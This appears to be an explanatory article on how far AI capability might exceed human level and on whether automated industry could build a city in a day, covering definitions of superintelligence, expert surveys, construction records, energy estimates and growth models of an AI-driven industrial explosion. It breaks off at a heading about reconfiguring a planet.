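# How far AI could rise above human level, and whether it could build a city in a day or rebuild a planet

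## What the question asks, and who expects what

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of computer programs to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as planning, proving theorems or writing software. Programs already do better than people at a growing number of tasks, and researchers disagree widely about how far this can go. Some expect AI to level off near the ability of a skilled person. Others forecast that machines will build a city in a day, or take a planet apart to make a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), thinks a large population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) within a year or two of starting work.

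A forecast of that kind makes two separate claims, that AI will become far more capable than people and that a lack of capability is nearly all that keeps us from building the spacecraft or the city. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. An AI might surpass every engineer alive and still have to wait years for a mine to open. AI no cleverer than today's engineers might also make a great deal of building possible, if there were enough of it and it worked cheaply.

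### Working out how hard a technology is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, complains that nearly all the effort has gone into the question of AI capability. Its staff find it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they did all of AI research. But they rarely see anyone work out how hard it would be to build a Dyson swarm or molecular nanotechnology. This matters because a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, no matter who develops it. They propose a three-step procedure.

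1. Pick one technology and define it concretely. Epoch AI's example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, which lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local material and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Make explicit assumptions about the AI: how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. One could assume, for instance, AI that can replace any remote worker and needs a single data-centre chip to run.
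3. Estimate how long this workforce would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

Parts of this already exist in exploratory engineering, where researchers work out a detailed physical route to a technology that nobody can yet build. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did this for the probes, including a procedure for dismantling planets. But such work usually makes no assumptions about AI. Epoch AI could think of only one public analysis that does, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Economists' growth forecasts are a poor substitute, because someone could know that AI would multiply world output a hundredfold and still not know whether people would have reached the stars.

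Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, he calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful predictions and that the failures might look much worse. Still, the example supports the idea that physics can sometimes show something is possible long before anyone can say when it will happen.

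It is also hard to model a mind much better than one's own. Epoch AI suggests first considering a billion AI systems that each match top human experts. If those could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they could not, smarter ones still might, and their failure would show which further ability the forecast depends on.

### Human level, AGI and superintelligence

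"Human level" means how well people perform a task, and it stays vague until someone says which people. The median person, the best expert and a large team of experts can perform at very different levels. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start, because current models already beat people in many respects but lack generality.

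Superintelligence has a much higher bar. The term means a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which excludes programs that excel in a single domain, such as DeepMind's Go player AlphaGo. Genewein and colleagues give a test that compares the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on one problem. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, that would mean outdoing 300,000 person-years of skilled work in one year.

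The experts in the test can use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise they could in principle build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them, and no machine could ever count as superior to people. A system that matched individual experts in every area but didn't exceed them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

Other definitions of superintelligence set different thresholds. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, under a petition from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the AI only has to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the physicist Max Tegmark gave the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. People who define superintelligence differently can therefore give different dates for it even if they agree about everything else.

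All of these definitions concern cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude robotics from their report, so a system could pass their test without having any machines that can build things.

### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

"Compute" means computing power. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, because a better algorithm has the same effect as more chips. Suppose a company trains its AI on 100 chips. The next year it spends 2.5 times as much, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, and its programmers find a method that gets the same result with a third of the computation. The company now has the equivalent of 100 × 2.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 1,125 of its old chips.

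Genewein and colleagues estimate those three yearly growth factors from roughly the last decade, and they round the product down to ten. Ten years at that pace would bring growth by a factor of ten billion, so for every copy of an AI running today, there could be more copies than there are people on Earth. They consider each factor uncertain, and other estimates put the gain from algorithms alone at six times a year.

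A tenfold increase in effective compute does not necessarily bring a tenfold increase in capability. If returns diminish, compute may have to grow exponentially for capability to rise linearly. It is also unclear what a tenfold increase in capability would mean. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered a November 2026 post in which Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The quoted warning gives no scale for that factor of 1,000. The capability gap, the distance between an AI system and human level, has a size only on a stated scale, such as the time a task takes, the share of problems solved or the odds of winning a game.

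### Ceilings, and stopping short of them

A ceiling is a level that performance cannot pass. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, some much higher than others.

- Limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn some facts, and loses a chess game that it takes over in a hopeless position against a competent opponent.
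- Limits of intelligence per unit of resource. With the best possible hardware and algorithms, an AI in our solar system still has one star to draw on, out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and spreading to the others is slow.
- Limits of the type of hardware. The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, as the best possible propeller plane falls short of a jet.
- Limits of the type of algorithm. A perfect neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, may get much less out of the same compute than some other method would. Someone who adds up long columns ever faster still loses to someone who has learned to multiply.
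- Limits of training data. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to explain how, and an AI that learns from text will find little about it there.
- Limits of the AI that starts the process. A system might be good at speeding up its own code and poor at thinking of new research directions. Its improvement would then run out early.

Ord separates them because people who discuss self-improving AI often assume, without saying so, that only the limits of intelligence itself could stop it. They then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If anything else on the list stops it first, that picture is wrong, and two AI systems with different starting points may end up at different levels.

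Progress can also stop below every one of these ceilings. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s because of fuel costs and the noise of supersonic flight, even though military jets fly far faster. AI could plateau in the same way if investors stopped paying for larger computers, if governments banned them, or if, as Ord suggests, the systems began to strain under their own size and complexity. A plateau near human level would therefore not be evidence that human level is close to the maximum.

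### The main positions

The classic argument for a large gap comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpassed every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design an even better one, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The argument gives a reason to expect a series of improvements, but it doesn't show how large each improvement would be or how soon the series would reach one of Ord's ceilings.

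In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to think that intelligence could rise far above the human level. Humans are roughly the first species on Earth clever enough to start a technological civilisation, and it would be a coincidence if the first were also near the best possible. Bostrom distinguished minds that are faster than ours, minds made of very many cooperating parts, and minds that are better in quality.

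Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so the machine could reach that speed even if it needed a thousand switching operations in a row to do the work of one neural signal. They intend this as a claim about what physics allows, and the argument is fairly strong for that purpose. It doesn't establish whether anyone will find the right program. It also applies only to thinking. A one-day laboratory test would still take a day, which a mind running 10,000 times faster would experience as 27 years.

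Genewein and colleagues reach a similar view of capability with a less dramatic argument. Programs can run faster on better hardware, be copied along with everything they have learned, and share experience directly. Brains have no equivalent advantages, and those of programs grow as computers improve. They therefore think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts whole organisations of AI systems. They are much more reserved about what would follow, and write that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Experiments on living things and societies run in real time, and building things takes time, energy and material. But they concede that one cannot tell from such general limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

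Other people expect strong limits. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because firms and institutions take that long to adapt. They also doubt that AI will rise far above human level in most real tasks. They think chess is unusual, and that human limitations are rarely severe enough for a machine to far outperform people who have good tools of their own. For example, they expect AI to have no great advantage in forecasting political events or persuading people.

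François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine reasoning, disputes the premise of Good's argument. He argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is always fitted to a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain achieves little on its own. He added that science has absorbed exponentially more people and money while advancing at a roughly steady pace. Chollet later defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Ord describes this kind of definition as capability per unit of input. Under such a definition, a system that does more because it used more data and compute has not become more intelligent. But a system could be inefficient by Chollet's measure and still outperform every expert.

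Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is hard to place among these camps. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. But in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rejected the idea that such AI would transform the world in days. He borrowed from economics the idea of returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when more intelligence goes into a task. The returns are low where other factors limit progress, including the speed of experiments, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. He thinks clever systems will find ways around some of these limits in time.

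Much of the dispute is over whether human experts already perform close to the best possible level in most tasks, and whether a shortage of intelligence is what currently holds back building and science. Both are questions of fact, and the answers may well vary from task to task.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest survey to ask researchers directly about AI vastly surpassing humans. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked respondents to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" had arrived, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and to estimate the chance of AI "vastly better than humans across all professions"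 two years and thirty years later. The median answer was 10% for two years and 60% for thirty. In 2016 the median for thirty years had been 50%.

The question starts well above AGI, with machines that already beat human workers at everything. The researchers were judging whether AI would go on from there to a vast lead, and the typical respondent thought this was more likely than not, but that it would happen slowly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, reports an earlier questionnaire from 2012 and 2013. It used a lower threshold, asking about machines that surpass any human in most professions.

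Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically after high-level machine intelligence. The medians were higher, at 20% after two years and 80% after thirty. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, each participant saw only one of three questions on the topic, so different people answered these two. The higher medians still make sense, because many cheap AI workers could speed up technology without any of them being vastly better than a person.

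These numbers deserve some caution, because the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The typical respondent put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when given a year and asked for the probability. The date for machines that outdo humans at every task was 2047, while the date for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116. In a newer round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, these dates were 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. About 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

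Forecasters outside those companies have tended to expect less. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories say about imminent superintelligence. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. In November 2026, about a year after that forecast came out, Common Dreams reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on with the company's AI, Claude.

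## Building a city in a day

Machines might build a city in a day by assembling prefabricated parts, or they might make everything, including the wiring, from raw materials such as ore, limestone and oil within the day. Human crews have already come close to one-day assembly for single buildings. Production from raw materials is much harder because it takes a great deal of energy and includes steps that nobody knows how to speed up. Whether anyone could ever have the resources for it depends on how fast automated industry could grow.

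### The fastest buildings so far

In Changsha, China, Broad Sustainable Building put up a 57-storey tower, Mini Sky City, in 19 working days, stacking steel modules at up to three floors a day. But the company had first spent four and a half months making the 2,736 modules, and the 19 days were split in two by a winter break, as Tang reported in *China builds 57-storey skyscraper* (2015). The crew also started from a finished foundation slab, and half the cladding was missing when the tower reached its full height, according to Morby in *Chinese top-out 57-floor tower in 19 days*.

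Broad Group, the parent company, also put up a ten-storey apartment block in 28 hours and 45 minutes, using three cranes. Dezeen's *Ten-storey stainless-steel apartment block built in 28 hours* describes modules the size of shipping containers that left the factory with wiring and interior finishes complete. On site, workers only had to unfold them, tighten the bolts and connect water and electricity.

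Extra crews can't speed up a tower much, because each floor rests on the one below, but they can work on all of a city's buildings at once. If each ten-storey modular block housed 200 people, a city of a million would need 5,000 blocks, and 15,000 cranes, three to a block, could finish them in little more than a day. That time excludes making the modules, levelling the ground, pouring the foundations and laying the pipes, which would all have to happen first.

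The emergency hospitals that China built in Wuhan in early 2020 also relied on work done beforehand. Leishenshan Hospital had 1,600 beds and took 12 days to build. *Ultra-rapid delivery of specialty field hospitals to combat COVID-19* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports over 3,000 factory-made units and, on the busiest day, more than 15,000 workers. The designers reused the layout of a hospital from the 2003 SARS epidemic and adapted modules already in production, according to Bailiss in *Leishenshan Hospital*. The site was a level car park with a reinforced concrete base 30 centimetres thick. The hospital took its first patients on 8 February but wasn't fully operational until 20 February, and its light modules weren't durable enough for permanent use.

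The builders of Huoshenshan, Leishenshan's sister hospital, had much worse ground, with a mud pond, a hill and a height difference of about ten metres. They still finished in nine days, but *Strategic management and risk control of emergency hospital construction* records that they too had the drawings of the 2003 hospital from the start. A commentator in Building Better Healthcare's *How did China build a hospital in eight days?* guessed that the Chinese had done all of the design and 90% of the construction in advance. The guess is probably too high for the design, at least at Leishenshan, where the engineers spent some 60 hours on the drawings and then kept changing them on site.

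Without such a head start, even a rich city with access to factory-made modules takes longer. In 2022, Hong Kong took 51 days to build a temporary 1,000-bed hospital and an isolation site with 10,000 beds, according to *Rapid construction of modular buildings for emergencies* by Chen, Jiang and colleagues. Converting an existing building was the quickest way to add beds. *Practice in Information Technology Support for Fangcang Shelter Hospital during COVID-19 Epidemic* describes how Wuhan turned an exhibition hall into wards with 2,000 beds in two days.

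Most of this preparation could be done faster. Broad made about 20 modules a day for its tower, and with ten times as many production lines it could have made them all in two weeks. So assembling a whole city in a day looks possible in principle with existing building methods, if someone pays for an enormous stock of modules and for cranes that would stand idle afterward. Better planning would help, since thousands of crews on one site are hard to coordinate. But greater intelligence would help only modestly here, because the builders mostly lacked finished parts and prepared ground.

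### Energy for a city of a million

Producing a city from raw materials takes far more than good logistics. This estimate assumes that each of a million residents needs about 100 tonnes of buildings, roads and pipes, and that a typical tonne contains 860 kg of concrete, 120 kg of steel and 20 kg of plastics. Damon Binder, the physicist who designed the minimal solar power system, uses figures of about 0.8 megajoules (MJ) to make a kilogram of concrete, 13 MJ for steel and 28 MJ for common plastics. One megajoule runs a small electric heater for about a quarter of an hour. The mixture takes 2.8 MJ per kilogram to make, or roughly 3.

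The whole city weighs 10¹¹ kg, so making it takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ joules. Doing that in a day would require 3.5 terawatts, about the average output of all the world's power stations combined. Over a year, the same city would need only about 10 gigawatts, the output of some ten large nuclear reactors.

The estimate is rough. A city of light steel modules might weigh a fraction of 100 tonnes per person, while one with tunnels and heavy industry could weigh more. Binder's figures also count the fuel that power stations burn to make electricity, so an industry that ran on solar power would need somewhat less energy. Even with light modules and solar power, a one-day city would take a lot of energy.

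A superintelligence could save energy by using less material, but it couldn't save much on each kilogram of metal. Separating a metal from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy set by chemistry. The best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap.

Delivering a hundred million tonnes of material in a day would take four million lorry loads of 25 tonnes each, or about 46 arriving every second. Fuel would matter little, since a 100 km trip adds only about 3% to the total energy needed. The roads and unloading bays would have to be in place beforehand.

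### Steps that take fixed time

Ten factories can make ten times as many bricks as one, but each brick takes just as long to fire. Binder collected such waiting times for *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow. He assumed that AI would eliminate all paperwork time and make most processes about three times as fast, but he left some of the times below unchanged because physics or chemistry determines them.

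| Step | Time | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced computer chips | 90 days, perhaps 30 with AI | many layers, one after another |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | the chemistry of hardening |
| Refining copper | 7 days | a stronger current makes the metal grow in branching spikes |
| Smelting aluminium | 1 day | the flow of metal through the molten bath |
| Firing porcelain insulators | 1 day | heating and cooling in the kiln |
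| Cooling cast steel until machines can handle it | 18 hours | loss of heat to the air |

When one step has to wait for another, the times add up. A copper cable needs refined copper, and a substation needs the cable. Large power transformers take about three months to make, not counting the years customers currently spend on the waiting list.

Builders can often avoid a slow step by choosing another material. Broad's tower has no concrete core, and aluminium can replace copper in most power lines. Waiting times also depend on the process used, so a new process might avoid them, though somebody would have to invent and test it first. But nobody knows how to turn ore and sand into a modern city with lifts, phones and hospitals within 24 hours. Builders who made the slow parts in advance would only be assembling the city in that time.

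### How fast automated industry could grow

A project that uses all the world's electricity for a day is infeasible today, but it would take only a small share of the output of an economy a hundred times larger. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that such an economy could come within years of AGI, even if AI never became superintelligent and nobody invented anything new. He considers the decisive change to be that an economy could manufacture its own workers.

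He works with input-output tables, in which the US government lists what each of about 400 industries buys from each of the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was off by a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

Write *x* for the list of what every industry produces in a year. One part of it, *Ax*, goes straight into other products, as steel goes into cars. Another part, *Dx*, replaces machines that wear out. If the economy grows at the rate *g*, it also needs new machines and buildings worth *gBx*, where *B* stands for the equipment that each industry needs per unit of yearly output. If people consume nothing, these uses add up to everything the economy makes:

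*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the largest *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

Suppose there is only one industry, a factory complex worth $100 million that makes machines and buildings worth $120 million a year. It uses up $30 million of this as inputs and another $10 million to replace worn-out equipment. The remaining $80 million expands the complex, so it grows at a rate of 0.8 a year. Anything that grows steadily at a rate *g* doubles in 0.69/*g* years, here about ten months.

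The complex's payback time, the time it takes to produce its own value, is 15 months. An economy's growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time of any industry it depends on, so its doubling time can't be shorter than 0.69 times that payback time. If power stations took two years to generate the energy needed to build new ones, an economy that ran on them would take at least 17 months to double, however cheap everything else became.

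Binder replaces each human worker with a robot, a share of a data centre, or both. A robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The table gives the results from *The AI Industrial Explosion* for factories that run day and night with realistic breaks for maintenance. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
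|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and a replacement for fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would make no sense without people to work in them. In an economy that grew at the maximum rate, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of 1%.

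The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that, starting from current US industries, energy production would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. Machinery output would double within months, but energy would grow more slowly because power stations are expensive to build and the country already has many of them. On these figures, the economy could double about five times within ten years of full automation if it reinvested nearly everything. If people consumed half of the output, the same growth would take a few years longer. If the whole world economy grew this way, building a city every day would take about 3% of its electricity after five doublings.

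In the detailed results of Binder's essay, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 11 to 18 months, which doesn't support well his claim that such an increase would make no significant difference. Doubling in 18 months is still very fast by historical standards, but the slowdown matters to anyone who doubts the price of $30,000 or the assumption that one server can replace more than a hundred workers.

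#### Whether the calculation can be trusted

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output is over 30% higher than in any year before. It reviews the arguments and concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because the predictions extend models beyond the conditions in which people have seen them work. This applies to Binder too, because Leontief's steel forecast covered five years of fairly ordinary growth and is weak evidence about an economy that turns most of its output into machines. But the basic result doesn't depend on one set of tables. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that machines able to replicate themselves would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research.

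Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could switch to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works if the workers can learn the remaining task, but much less well if that task is, say, repairing the machines that make advanced chips.

Some of Binder's readers suspect that chips are the real bottleneck. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one pointed to the long lead times of a very complex industry that would have to grow enormously. Binder answered that chip factories make up only a small share of the equipment the economy would need, and that building more capacity can compensate for long lead times. He admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. A model that treats all chips as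 one product can't show a shortage of the machines needed to make only the best chips.

Another reader wondered who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Demand would last for a while, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth would depend on people who want things that have no natural limit, such as military superiority. Binder's calculation covers only what industry could produce, so it can't be used to predict how much anyone would want to produce.

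The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, doubts that the planet could support even today's population at an American standard of living. He writes that at growth of 10% a year, the large economies would soon run out of farmland, water, energy and almost everything else. Binder's figures for metals are fairly reassuring. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment per tonne, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. The same increase for oil and gas would roughly halve the growth rate. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and a switch to solar or nuclear power would then bring the doubling time closer to two years. Farmland and water matter little for making machines, but Fukuyama's objection remains for feeding people, which depends heavily on both.

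#### What cleverer methods would add

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops his assumption that factories keep today's production methods and lets them choose whichever previously used methods suit cheap robot labour. Companies would no longer need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They would build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because making a machine last 30 years wastes material when the economy doubles every year. Some would return to methods from 1947, when steel mills used more workers and less machinery per tonne of steel. The economy's doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

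At this speed, waiting times begin to matter more than productivity. Suppose that equipment could reproduce itself at a rate *a* if there were no delay, but that new equipment starts working only after a time *τ*. The growth rate then has to satisfy

*g* = *a* e^(−*gτ*)

With *a* = 1 per year and a delay of half a year, the economy doubles in about a year. If engineers make the equipment ten times as productive, it doubles in about three months. Without the delay, the same improvement would cut the doubling time from eight months to 25 days. An AI that invented much better factories would therefore gain much less from them until it could also build them faster. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest large projects so far, took 168 days to build, and Binder thinks robot crews might finish such buildings in three to six months.

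### A power grid that doubles in weeks

Energy is the slowest part of this economy to reproduce. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy that went into making them, and most of their mass is there so they can survive decades outdoors. Binder's minimal solar design instead uses a plastic film that lasts one year and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll it out on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film would generate electricity with two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light very well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, would supply power at night, and aluminium lines would carry electricity over 1,000 km.

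Making the whole system takes about 0.9 MJ for each watt of average output. One watt adds up to 0.086 MJ in a day, so the system produces as much energy as it took to make in a little over ten days. If energy were the only limit, the grid could double in about a week.

But building the smelters and factories that produce the grid also takes energy. Normally this hardly matters, because a smelter runs for decades. When everything doubles within weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old, so the energy used to build them is spread over little output. Including that energy raises the doubling time to 13 days, and adding the wait for materials and new factories to be ready raises it to 16. Across Binder's designs, the doubling time stays below about a month even if every shipment between two steps is delayed by 12 days.

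A few parts of the design remain unproven. Nobody makes such perovskite cells on a large scale yet, and the catalyst in the batteries has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would need to work for a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at about 100 terawatts, five to six times what humanity uses now, but seawater contains more iodine, and panels without caesium should be possible.

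The 16 days are a limit on how fast one industry could grow, not a forecast for the whole economy, which can't double faster than the inputs it needs. In Binder's tables for present-day industry, completely free energy would shorten the minimum doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He expects mining and smelting to keep up with his solar grid, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose long supply chains are hard to analyse from physics alone.

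The film in this design yields about 40 watts per square metre, so supplying the 3.5 terawatts needed to build a city in a day would take some 87,000 square kilometres of it, an area slightly larger than Austria. The film takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it, so making this much would take about ten times as much energy as building the city. Building this fast would make sense only for someone who planned to go on building.

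### Copying as fast as animals do

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a similar build-up that begins earlier, with people. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects AI to take over thinking before physical work, partly because data about physical tasks are expensive to collect. Binder is more optimistic, arguing that a system able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate a robot.

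AI could direct human workers in the meantime, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising them. Forethought guesses that each worker might become twice as productive and firms three times as well run, and that office workers who had lost their jobs would double the number of people doing physical work. Together this would raise physical output about tenfold. The weak point of this estimate is that it takes the best firms and workers as a model for all the others. A top firm may owe its lead to a good location or a popular product, which other firms can't copy by following advice. Binder allows for this in his own figures by assuming that AI could close only about a third of the gap between factories.

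Robot factories then replace the human workers. Forethought estimates a first doubling time of about a year by comparing the yearly output of US manufacturers with the value of their equipment. Binder makes a similar comparison in more detail. Growth would then accelerate, because industries learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

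The number of robots on Earth can't keep growing forever. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet could power about 100 trillion robots if each used as little energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots manufacturers had built by 2025. Any further growth would have to happen in space. Forethought estimates how short the doubling time could become by the time robots reach this limit, and its estimates range from a few days to less than a second. Learning curves can't support a forecast across a billionfold increase in the number of robots.

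Forethought therefore relies more on living things for its upper limit on how fast machines could copy themselves. Some bacteria double within hours, fruit flies within days, and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. Forethought concludes that self-copying machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence on their own, since nobody knows whether they carry over to machines and one can always pick a different animal. Rats also don't need to make rolled steel or computer chips to reproduce, and the fastest algae, which double in a couple of hours, don't supply electricity or support buildings.

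The organisms or machines that multiply quickly don't have to be the ones that do the construction. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* imagined artificial organisms that multiply like fruit flies, then merge and metamorphose into larger living robots that build ordinary factories. Another commenter, on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, suggested shrinking the machines. Many industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, and he calculated that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks. Part of its output could go into full-sized goods. But furnaces and electric motors don't follow this rule, as he noted, so the slowest miniature process might still limit how fast the shop doubles.

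Nanotechnology is the final stage in Forethought's account. If molecule-sized machines could build almost anything, many of the waiting times above would disappear, since nobody would have to cast, cure or ship large parts. Binder thinks nanotechnology would change less than people expect if power still had to be stored overnight and sent across a country, because batteries and cables would need roughly as much material as before. But if tiny machines did all their work where the sunlight fell, energy production might double within several days.

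Even then, local sunlight would not supply enough energy to build a city in a day. A sunny site of 500 square kilometres receives about 200 watts per square metre on average, or 0.1 terawatts in total. If building takes 3 MJ per kilogram, perfect panels would need about five weeks to collect enough energy. Nanotechnology might need less energy, perhaps half as much for steel, but real panels would lose most of the light.

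Bringing the energy in from outside would overheat the site. The 3.5 terawatts come to 7,000 watts per square metre. Even if only half of that turned into heat on the site, it would warm the ground more than 15 times as strongly as the sun does. Molecular machines would therefore have to make most of the material elsewhere or work more slowly.

### Permission to build

Broad Group planned a 220-storey tower, Sky City, which it wanted to finish within months. Construction stalled soon after it began, amid safety fears and without government approval, and Dezeen mentions reports that the foundations became a fish farm. The company's Mini Sky City got its permits but lost 40 of its planned 97 storeys because of a nearby airport, according to Construction Management. Broad Group could have assembled those 40 storeys in about two weeks.

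Fukuyama thinks this is the normal case. Engineers already know what a good water system looks like, he writes, but poor cities still lack one because residents don't want to pay for it, employees fear for their jobs, shop owners don't want their streets torn up, and armed gangs profit from selling water. In his view, a superintelligence might understand all this and still be unable to change it. Cheap robots would address the objection to cost, and they could dig up a street in a night. But employees would fear for their jobs even more, and the gangs would still lose their income.

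He adds that new products need long rounds of trial and error, which no amount of intelligence can replace with simulation. This is a serious objection to forecasts of nanotechnology, but a weaker one for a city of familiar buildings, because earlier builders have already done the trial and error. The hospital designers in Wuhan could work so fast because they relied on the experience of 2003.

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it. If one American state bans the robots, they go to another state, which then collects the profits. If the United States bans them and China doesn't, China soon has a far larger industry. In July 2026, New York became the first state to halt large data centres for a year, as The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 14, 2026* (2026) noted. By Binder's reasoning, the developers would build elsewhere.

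This is a good argument that rapid growth would start somewhere, at least if no agreement covers every country with the necessary materials, but it is weak evidence about any particular city. Factories can move to an empty region with a willing government, but people want a better water system where they already live, and their neighbours may object to the construction. The wait for a permit depends on who has the right to say no, and better machines don't shorten it. China's leaders could clear the way for two hospitals within hours because there was an epidemic and the state controlled the sites. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian regimes would have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, so that one of them might lose the race to AGI and still end up with the largest industry.

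## Taking a planet apart

"Reconfiguring" a planet could mean giving it a different atmosphere, moving it to another orbit, or dismantling it for material. Each would take far more energy than building a city. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW), while 173,000 TW of sunlight reach Earth. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in total, about two billion times what reaches Earth, and nearly all of it escapes into space.

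### A new atmosphere or a new orbit

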